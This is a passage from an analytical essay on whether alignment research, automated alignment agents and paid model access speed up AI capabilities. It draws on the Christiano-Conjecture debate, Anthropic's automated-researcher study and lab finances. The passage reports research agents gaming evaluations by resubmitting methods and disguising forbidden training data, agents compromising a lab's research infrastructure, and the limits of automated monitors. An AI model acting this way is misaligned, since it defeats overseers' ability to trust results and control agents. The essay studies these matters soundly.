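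*C* may also be higher than it was. He expected it to rise as the wider world responded to AI, because more useful preparation would be under way. If it has reached 30, his range becomes 3% to 30%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies alignment, holds that alignment research has to proceed step by step, while capability researchers can divide up their work. If he is right, losing time is especially harmful to alignment. Christiano disagreed, and thought Soares had offered no real evidence.

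Other corrections support Christiano's position. In his view, capability research accounts for less than 30% of what brings powerful AI closer. The rest includes more computing power and experience with products. He therefore put the harm nearer to 1% of the benefit. He also pointed out that if safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics to avoid side effects, they would crowd into the others and lose much more than they would by doing 30% less work.

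The side effects are small in Christiano's model because safety researchers are few and aren't trying to improve capabilities. This reasoning doesn't extend to a general research tool such as a literature assistant, which capability researchers can use directly. Suppose the assistant speeds up both fields by 5%. Each field then gains a twentieth of a month every month, and with *C* at 10 the harm is ten times the benefit. If capability research is counted as 30% of what drives progress, the harm is three times the benefit. On these figures, the assistant does net good only if its percentage speedup of safety research is at least three times its speedup of capability research. This is easier to achieve if capability researchers already have something nearly as good.

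Christiano was worried about people who advance AI on purpose to make it safer. He considered that "a way bigger deal" than the side effects of safety work, and thought OpenAI was probably bad for existential safety overall. So he and Conjecture agreed more about deliberate acceleration than their argument about RLHF suggests.

### The overhang argument

An overhang is capability that people could already get from existing models or computers but haven't yet used. The fear is that someone will release it all at once. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, so that people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would be slower at first and then more abrupt. A toolmaker can make the same argument for building a scaffold, since it is arguably better for people to learn gradually what today's models can do than to be surprised later.

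Conjecture replied that nobody can clearly separate using up an overhang from discovering new capabilities, and that there is no theory of which abilities are safe in which model. A technique that is harmless with GPT-3 may be dangerous with GPT-4, and if developers know about it early, they will build it into later models from the start. The same complaint applies to evaluators who build strong scaffolds to find out what a model can do. Shah didn't think this answered Christiano's point that discovering capabilities has the benefit of removing overhangs.

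Conjecture cited chain-of-thought prompting as evidence, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text game built on OpenAI's models, knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and the delay slowed progress drastically. Once it was public, labs began to fine-tune models to reason this way. If that is right, it is an example of the feedback route, because people using an application found a technique that labs later trained into models.

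Christiano doubted the story. He thought that labs had discussed the technique many times, that it caught on once models were good enough to benefit from it, and that any delay had almost no effect on timelines. In 2023 he also asked what significant gain had come from training models to use it. Labs have since trained generations of reasoning models to work through long chains of thought, so the technique mattered a great deal. But if earlier models were too weak to use it well, publishing it sooner would have changed little.

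In his example, making AI look better now brings its present abilities forward by a year but AGI forward by only six months, because investment, computing power and training new researchers all take time. The world loses a year now and gets half a year back later. The loss and the gain cancel out if a year near the arrival of AGI is worth twice as much as a year now. He thought time near the arrival of AGI was significantly more valuable, because people will invest more in safety when the danger is close and safety research will be more useful then. But he claimed only that this offsets much of the harm from faster progress, and he still thought faster progress was probably harmful on balance by 2023.

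The result depends on both figures. If acceleration brings AGI forward by nine months instead of six, only three months are regained, and counting them double offsets only half the loss. Christiano thought progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around GPT-3, though he said he might later decide that even the progress of 2023 had helped. Conjecture placed the change closer to GPT-2.

Some evidence suggests that time lost to a large technical advance is not regained through slower progress later. A participant from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, described unpublished work on this question. In data on AI and other technologies, large advances seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress, which suggests that they bring later milestones forward permanently. However, the dataset was small, and the participant said that nobody had done rigorous statistics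 on it.

Another participant named two conditions under which using up an overhang is clearly good. It must be almost certain that someone will use it up sooner or later, and using it up early must not set off further progress, for instance by impressing investors or giving researchers new ideas. A toolmaker who makes the overhang argument would struggle to meet the second condition, because successful products and public demonstrations tend to have both effects.

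*In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve*, an April 2023 reply to Conjecture, defends acceleration with the example of John von Neumann, who helped design the first nuclear weapons and later advocated mutually assured destruction. The post credits that doctrine with helping to prevent nuclear war. The analogy is poor because deterrence works when governments control their weapons and want to survive, whereas Conjecture fears a system that nobody controls.

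### Safety work that makes release more likely

The *A* × *B* × *C* estimate measures only how much sooner capable AI arrives. Safety work might also persuade a developer to release a dangerous system it already has (the clearance route). This is dangerous because a company collects the profit from a new system but bears only a small part of the harm if the system causes a global catastrophe, so it will accept more risk than everyone else should.

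Suppose a company will release a system if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. Safety researchers reduce that chance from 20% to 4%, so the company releases a system it would otherwise have kept back. The public now faces a 4% risk instead of none.

But the company might have released the system anyway, because of competition or because it underestimated the danger. In that case the researchers cut the risk from 20% to 4%. If *p* is the probability of release without their work, the risk without them is 20% × *p*, so their work lowers the risk whenever *p* is above 20%. Even when *p* is lower, the argument depends on the company never releasing the unimproved system. If the company waited a year and then released it, the 20% risk would only have been postponed.

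The argument is stronger when the work only appears to make systems safer. Nobody would buy a household robot that occasionally killed babies, so its makers must fix that fault to build a business. If the faults of much more capable systems are of a different kind, the fix earns the company money and confidence without making its later systems safer. The worst case is one where alignment is very hard, the people in charge don't realise it, and failures appear suddenly instead of growing gradually. Some critics think much safety work is like this. Christiano fairly replied that their main objection should then be that the work doesn't produce safety, since it would be a waste even if it had no side effects.

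Critics often cite ChatGPT. Alignment researchers at OpenAI had used RLHF to make models follow instructions, which helped turn a language model into a popular product. Competitors then hurried to catch up, and billions of dollars flowed into the field. Defenders of the research blame OpenAI's decision to launch the product free to the public. They point out that Anthropic had earlier trained a similar assistant and used it for research with little publicity. That is a good reason to hold a lab responsible for how it releases a product, but it is less reassuring for an outside toolmaker, who has no say over what a lab does with a useful result.

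Refusing to do anything that might hasten release would also rule out too much. Public warnings about extinction draw attention and investment to AI, yet few critics want to stop giving them. Governance tools can help by making it harder for a company to apply its own 5% limit. If regulators could detect and block a release at 4%, safety researchers would have less reason to worry that their progress would be used to justify releasing a model.

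### Lending labs legitimacy and staff

Remmelt (2024) argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that technical safety researchers can be expected to do harm by working at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The first reason is that they can't catch up while engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the world. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products. And a colleague who hears about a dangerous capability may be inspired to build it. An agent that runs alignment experiments inside a lab would spread such findings faster.

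Safety staff also help give a lab a reputation for care, which is valuable because labs depend on employees, customers and regulators who could turn against them. A lab can point to its alignment researchers when legislators consider stricter rules and when it recruits engineers who would otherwise stay away, some of whom will work on capabilities. Anthropic has long presented itself as the more responsible of the leading companies, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

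Some well-known safety thinkers join the labs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. An outside organisation that pays to use a model helps the lab much less than someone who joins it. But besides its fees, it may give the lab a respectable customer to mention, and its staff may become attractive recruits.

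Benjamin Hilton replied to Remmelt on behalf of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and lists jobs at labs. He disagreed that safety research at labs does more harm than good, and said that working at a lab, even in a role unrelated to safety, could be the best step for some readers. The strongest argument on his side is that if every worried researcher left, the labs would probably carry on with staff who worried less. Safety staff can also learn what a lab is doing, influence colleagues and, if the lab behaves recklessly, tell the public.

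A critic can fairly ask how often worried employees slow a lab down. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to PBS. Many of them probably took the warning more seriously because he had worked at a leading lab, which supports the case for having worried people inside. But he gave the warning as he left, and a single resignation is little evidence that the colleagues who stay can slow a lab down.

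## The labs' case for putting their own models to work on alignment

Frontier labs share some of the critics' fear that alignment research will fall behind. They want to speed it up with the same models that are speeding up capability research. They argue that AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors and that there are too few human alignment researchers to keep up, so models must do a large part of the alignment work too. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have many more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. They built agents to study how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it, and report that these agents outperformed human researchers.

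The labs made an older form of the argument in 2023. Anthropic maintained in *Core Views on AI Safety* that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that discussing safety and capabilities separately was a "false dichotomy". These were reasons to give safety researchers frontier models to study, and so for a careful lab to train such models. Hendrycks and Mazeika had already suggested leaving that training to the rest of the field. Anthropic (2026) repeated the claim about close contact in its agenda for the Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects on the world from inside the lab.

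By 2026 the labs wanted the models to do the research too. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether models that now help to develop their successors could give alignment researchers the same help. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it was pursuing automated research partly because this could help "solve alignment" and build defences against more capable AI. It also wrote that it couldn't assume alignment would keep pace. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a separate post at the same time, calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

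The argument is weaker for a lab than for an outsider. Carlsmith wants safety research to use AI labour because capability research will, and treats fast capability research as a given. An outside researcher can reasonably do the same, but a lab's managers help decide how fast capability research goes. If they moved half of their research agents from capabilities to alignment, alignment would have less to keep pace with. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answers by pointing to competition, saying that for one company to stop training while its rivals pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). This is the replaceability argument again, and it supports continuing to train models more than it supports any particular division of agents between alignment and capabilities.

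### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

In August 2026 Anthropic published a detailed test of whether models can do alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten faults out of other models:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
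| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, asserts something that it internally represents as false |
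| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source in front of it doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

The agents worked on one failure at a time, each in a small, openly available model with two to seven billion parameters. Four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent the new weights to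 a separate evaluator. The agents shared their results and code, so each could build on the others' work.

The agents could use any training method and build their own training data. However, they could not teach the small model to imitate Claude or another frontier model, use a larger model to generate data, or train on material from the benchmarks (the standard tests used to measure success). Without these limits, an agent could have copied Claude's good behaviour into the small model and learned nothing about how to produce it when there is no better model to imitate.

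Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

For example, if a model's score on a deception benchmark rises from 0.40 to 0.85, training has closed 0.45/0.60, or 75%, of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions closed. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and did nothing on a third therefore scored zero. The evaluator also tested college-level knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at one of them.

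The agents made progress on all ten failures. According to Anthropic, their methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The leading methods also improved scores on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced nearly every failure when Petri, an automated auditing tool, tried to provoke it in simulated conversations.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. Only four of the seven failures had a human idea that both passed the capability check and scored above zero, and on those four the agents needed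 an average of 8.6 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents, unlike the people, could see how their ideas scored and revise them. The agents' winning score was also the best of roughly 150, and the best of many noisy measurements is usually a little too high. The most striking figures are on deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%, but the human figure is an average of six people's proposals. Anthropic says the agents' best method on deception performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

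Chen and colleagues see the results as support for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. That seems right for faults that people can already measure. But the results give little reason to expect the same success on problems such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, where agents have no benchmark for measuring their progress. The report's title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is therefore too broad.

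Most of the experiment also didn't need a frontier lab. The target models were open to anyone, and an outside team could have rented Claude to run the agents. Only one part required the close contact that Anthropic says safety research needs. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and asked it to reduce all ten failures together. This version had been through little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap in Petri's audits. The released Opus 4.8, with its full alignment training, reached 72%. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the audits covered only the ten failures that the agent was trying to fix.

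### How much of the labs' AI labour goes to alignment

If models must do alignment work because they already do capability work, a lab should be able to say how much of each they do. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates how far Claude has taken over the tasks of developing AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the third of its five levels above zero, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At the fourth it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, and it at least collaborated on more than 90%. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

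Anthropic, which counts safety work as AI R&D, reported that about 6% of its computing power for AI R&D went to safety in one week of July. For the R&D carried out by AI systems, the share was about 12%. If the second pool is part of the first, safety work relied on AI labour about twice as heavily as the rest of Anthropic's research did, which fits the company's argument. But the AI systems used about seven times as much computing power on other R&D as on safety.

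Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers these shares conservative and points out that some safety research needs people's time more than it needs computers. The shares also aren't the weights used to calculate the 26%. A company could reach that figure with agents leading capability work while people did the alignment research by hand, or the other way round. The index can't show whether alignment is keeping pace unless Anthropic calculates it separately for safety and for everything else.

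OpenAI provides even less information. In *Research acceleration*, it said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at API prices, and agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. People still set the priorities and judged the results. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

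OpenAI sorted this agent work by stage: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Experiments on deception and on training efficiency both count as "running". It counts anyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or maintain its computers. OpenAI says an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, but it gives no separate figure for alignment, so its measurements can't show how often agents are used for alignment research.

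### Three tests for an alignment agent inside a lab

Agent C, the hypothetical agent that designs and runs alignment experiments for a frontier lab, could lead to more capable models sooner if its results enter the next model's training, if its software also works for capability research, or if its success lets the lab train or release a model earlier than it otherwise would.

#### Do its results enter the next model's training?

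In the August study, the agents trained small models that other organisations had already released, and Anthropic used its ordinary alignment training for the version of Opus 4.8 that customers use. But Anthropic says it might one day want Claude to align its stronger successors directly, and it plans further tests on production-grade models. If those tests succeed, agent C's results will go into every new model.

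That would change the model's weights without necessarily making it more capable. For example, a model doesn't get better at chemistry just because it stops flattering its users. However, the study's capability check doesn't settle the matter, because it rejected methods that made a model worse at mathematics but accepted methods that made it better. Checking for capability externalities, as Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed, would mean reporting the gains too.

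Using models for alignment work can also save time and money. Anthropic says Sonnet 5's recipe is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure. The recipe didn't quite match that procedure's result, even on the ten failures it was designed for. But if a better version cut the alignment stage of training from six weeks to one, a lab could finish its next model five weeks earlier, even if the recipe added nothing to the model's capabilities.

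#### Does its software work for capability research?

Chen and colleagues gave their agents only alignment targets, but another team could easily change the target. The evaluator already scored mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following, so a team could make mathematics the goal and use the deception benchmarks as the check. The rest of the software reads papers, proposes methods, trains a model and ranks the results, and it would do the same for any target that can be scored. TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) presented the study as an early look at models training other models, which accurately describes the software but not its purpose.

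The agents might do less well on a capability target. Half an hour of training can teach a model to stop asserting things it already represents as false, because only its behaviour has to change, but it can't teach the model much new mathematics. Developers have also usually worked hard on their models' mathematics scores, so there are probably fewer easy improvements left than for sycophancy.

Larger capability experiments also need far more computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research computing power on experiments and 10% on final training runs. An agent that can test 150 ideas on a small model with little computing power can't do the same with ideas that can only be judged at large scale.

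There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A capability team wouldn't need to forbid its agents from copying a stronger model, and copying is often the quickest way to improve a weak one. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research whose results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures. Chen and colleagues themselves worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Researchers can check a solution to a coding problem by running tests, but the dangerous failures of future models may appear only after the models have worked independently for days.

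The same agents would most likely speed up some capability work, especially further training on mathematics and programming, and do little for the rest. Someone could test this directly with few resources by running the agents on the same small models for the same 48 hours, with a capability benchmark as the target, and comparing how much of the gap they closed.

Anyone can do this, because Anthropic released the software. Anthropic researchers have released similar tools before. Wen and colleagues published the code for their weak-to-strong agents, and Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, released an agent that automatically trains safety failures out of models. Publication lets universities and small organisations align their own models, and lets outsiders check the results. It also means agent C's effect on capability research extends beyond the lab. The largest labs probably gain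 least from such a release, since they can build something similar themselves.

#### Does its success let the lab go ahead?

OpenAI describes capability progress as depending on a chain of steps, where a failure at any one can hold up the rest. The steps include designing an improvement, building the infrastructure to test it, and catching "unsafe or misaligned behavior during training". On this description, an agent that catches misaligned behaviour faster helps advance capabilities through its safety work.

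On July 20, 2026, for example, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with heavy restrictions. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Suppose that gathering this evidence takes staff three weeks and agent C three days. If nothing else is holding up the training run, using the agent brings the run forward by 18 days.

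That doesn't make the agent harmful, since the lab might otherwise have lost patience and carried on with weaker evidence. The clearance effect is largest when a lab follows its own rules, because only then does a missing safety result delay anything. Fortune reported in June that Anthropic's revised safety policy left the company significantly less constrained by its own rules. An alignment result probably enables less further development at a company that would go ahead without it, but that doesn't count in the company's favour.

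A pause may also delay less than it seems to. On August 7 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that one of its models, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted it to more secure research environments. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the following week, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that computing power naturally moves to other uses when new controls arrive.

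Agent C should therefore be held responsible for less than the full length of any pause it ends. If a lab's computers would have spent the two weeks training other models, ending the pause early only moves some of that work to the most capable model. That still matters, because the most capable model is the one people worry about. A safety rule covering a single model also slows such a lab down much less than a rule covering all its computing power would.

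### Models that watch and grade other models

Labs also use their models for oversight and governance. A model can grade the answers in a safety evaluation, read an incident's records to find where an agent went wrong, or draft sections of a risk report for staff to correct. Labs learn very little from this work about how to train a better model. It affects capabilities mainly by letting people supervise far more AI labour than they could watch themselves.

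According to Raj, Anthropic had around 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people saw about 50 of them. At ten minutes each, reading all the flagged transcripts would take more than 400 full-time staff.

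Without automatic monitoring, Anthropic would have to run fewer agents or leave many of them unwatched. If it would have run fewer, the monitor has made more capability research possible, but if it would have left them unwatched, the monitor has mainly made the lab safer. The second case is plausible in such a competitive industry, but a lab that makes this argument is admitting that it would have run its agents recklessly without the monitor.

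The monitors also have weaknesses. In the August study, Opus 4.8 reviewed the work of agents that also ran on Opus 4.8, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Others had disguised forbidden training data. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model's misbehaviour still tends to show in its written reasoning, but warns that this might not hold for future models. If such reviews became less reliable without anyone noticing, a risk report based on them could help to clear a model for release on weaker evidence.

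### How much faster AI makes AI research

All of these effects matter more if AI is already speeding up AI research a great deal. Anthropic uses a doubling of research speed as one yardstick. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's August 2026 risk report says AI has made internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

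That is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work. Suppose for simplicity that a lab does its tasks one after another, and that the 26% is a share of the time they used to take. If the AI-led tasks now took no time at all and the others took as long as before, research would run 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. A smaller speedup across more of the work can have a larger effect. If 90% of the work went 2.25 times as fast, research would run twice as fast, because it would take 0.1 + 0.9/2.25, or half, of the old time. Converting an automation index into a rate of progress therefore requires knowing how much time AI saves on each task.

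The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. An agent that reviewed code for safety problems could remove that bottleneck. If it did, it would speed up capability work more than an agent that wrote more code.

The labs' own estimates call for caution. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, and didn't think its section on automated R&D adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR thought a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. It also said the argument didn't account for the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it fully. These criticisms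 don't show that the August estimate is wrong, but an outsider shouldn't treat "less than twice as fast" as a measurement.

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. How strong this loop is depends on elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one thing that a 1% change in another produces. The acceleration sustains itself if

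*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

where *a* is how much existing algorithmic progress directly affects the rate of further progress, *b* is how much greater AI capability raises that rate, and *c* is how much better algorithms raise capability. For example, if *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, the total is 0.7. Progress would then gradually slow down unless the lab kept adding people or computers, even though AI was helping with the research.

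Cunningham and colleagues connected their model to data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They calculated that the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9%, and they think the figure has been rising. Research productivity doubles after about eight points at 9% a point, and after about five at 15%. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, the two Claude models in the alignment experiment, are two points apart, so by this estimate the better one would make research about 19% more productive than the other would. The calculation uses gains reported by engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

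A lab can't use the gap between 9% and 15% to show that its agents don't advance capabilities, because falling short of the threshold means only that the process wouldn't keep accelerating by itself. AI can still bring the next model forward by months, and a lab that keeps buying computers doesn't need a self-sustaining loop. The lack of a visible surge isn't conclusive either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how improvements carry over from one generation of AI to the next, and finds that they can begin to amplify one another before any acceleration is visible. Rapid progress can also occur without such amplification.

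Neither estimate separates alignment agents from the rest. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's June report on AI building itself didn't separate AI's contribution to recent progress from the contributions of more computing power, more data and human research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish how they divide their research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. To answer the question about agent C, a lab would also have to report how many of those advances came from alignment work, and how many days earlier a training run or release began because of an alignment result.

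## Whether paying for model access speeds up AI development

Any organisation that builds on a rented model pays for it, so even one whose tool only compares incident-reporting rules could speed up AI development through its payments. But this happens only if the payment becomes revenue for a lab and leads the lab to spend more than it otherwise would have, the extra spending buys chips or staff for research, and the research produces a better model sooner. Outsiders can now check several of these steps for one lab, because in October 2026 Anthropic published its accounts in a prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI has filed only confidentially.

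### From the bill to the lab's revenue

Customers who pay by use supplied $26.3 billion, or 79%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions supplied the rest, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research company Sacra. The API share may be lower, because some customers pay by use for Anthropic's own products.

Only part of what customers pay for model access is left to fund AI development. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Claude through their cloud accounts, and those companies keep a fee. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* puts such sales at 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also has to pay to run the model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar after the cost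 of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. A year earlier, those figures were 12 cents and 2 cents. It was therefore roughly true in early 2025 that a toolmaker's fees to Anthropic did little more than cover the cost of running the model, but it is no longer true.

Those are averages, and one more customer may add much less. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that the company spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing capacity, which cost significantly more than capacity under long contracts. Anthropic makes less profit on customers it serves with that capacity. If it has no capacity to spare, another customer may replace one who leaves.

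A customer may also switch to a rival lab. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. The move probably had little effect on the total paid to frontier labs. An organisation could avoid paying a frontier lab by using a model with public weights, but whoever runs that model still needs chips that a lab might want.

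### Whether labs are short of money

When OpenAI began selling ChatGPT subscriptions for $20 a month in 2023, people who feared AI debated whether to boycott them. One participant argued that subscriptions made no difference because the big labs weren't short of money. If OpenAI needed another billion dollars, it would sell a billion dollars' worth of shares. Subscriptions might raise the share price, but that would let the existing owners give up less of the company for the same billion without giving OpenAI more to spend.

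Anthropic's accounts seem to support this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its savings earned more than $1 billion of interest in six months, according to *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* (Muppidi and Hirsch). Anthropic then went public in November. It received about $79.4 billion from the offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and a private sale to chip and cloud companies raised another $26 billion.

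The argument is partly right, as some arithmetic shows. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the share sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. That is about 19 times the $80 billion that Sacra estimates for its annualised revenue in October. If investors applied the same multiple to every extra dollar of revenue, a customer paying $1 million a year would raise Anthropic's value by about $19 million. The public offering covered a little over 5% of the company, and 5% of $19 million is about $1 million. That million would have gone to the lab if Anthropic had set out to sell a fixed number of shares, but would have stayed with existing shareholders if it had set out to raise a fixed sum.

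Anthropic's share sale fits neither case exactly, but it is closer to the second. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated the day before pricing, lists a planned offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of that range. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83, for $81.3 billion. It raised more money when investors turned out to be keener. This was a single sale, and the investors had many reasons for being keen, but it counts against the idea that a lab decides how much money it needs and raises no more.

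Anthropic's spending commitments offer a better reply to the 2023 argument. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts them at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year and about $447.5 billion due before 2031. The cash Anthropic held in September and the money from November's sales total roughly $237 billion. That is more than three times what it owes in the first year, but only about half of what it owes before 2031. The rest has to come from customers, or from investors and lenders who believe customers will pay. A lab with the same savings but no customers could hardly have signed those contracts.

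Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. Customers' payments covered the lab's operations, including research, while most of its investors' money sat in the bank. Anthropic could easily have used its savings to replace the revenue from one small customer, but it couldn't have replaced the revenue from all of them for long. The claim that labs aren't short of money is therefore convincing when applied to one toolmaker's bill, but not to customers' payments as a whole.

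### Whether successful applications draw in investors

Besides bringing in fees, an application might help a lab by exciting investors. Forethought expected this effect to be small for peripheral tools and roughly offset by the talent those tools draw away.

Investors react to news about a lab's business. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances. But technology shares were falling everywhere at the time. A few weeks later, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at about $2 trillion again. Swings that large make it hard to isolate the effect of revenue, let alone that of one application.

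Anthropic probably impressed investors mainly through the growth of its sales to businesses, much of which came from writing software. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* credits the company's early focus on coding with attracting a steady stream of business customers. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with it, and about 250 spend at least $10 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The developer of a policy-comparison tool with a $1 million bill would be one customer among thousands, and investors would have no particular reason to hear of the tool. ChatGPT did bring a lot of money into AI, but it was a lab's own product rather than a tool built by a customer.

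A successful outside application is more likely to attract investors to the company that made it than to the AI lab whose model it uses. If a start-up raises $10 million and spends $3 million of it on model access, its investors have helped the lab. But that $3 million is already included in the start-up's API bill, so an estimate of its effect should count it only once.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade daily, researchers could test for a larger effect by checking whether the share price moves when a major outside application launches or switches to a rival's model. The test wouldn't work for small customers, because adding $19 million to a company worth $1.5 trillion changes its value by about a thousandth of one per cent.

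### From money to chips, and from chips to models

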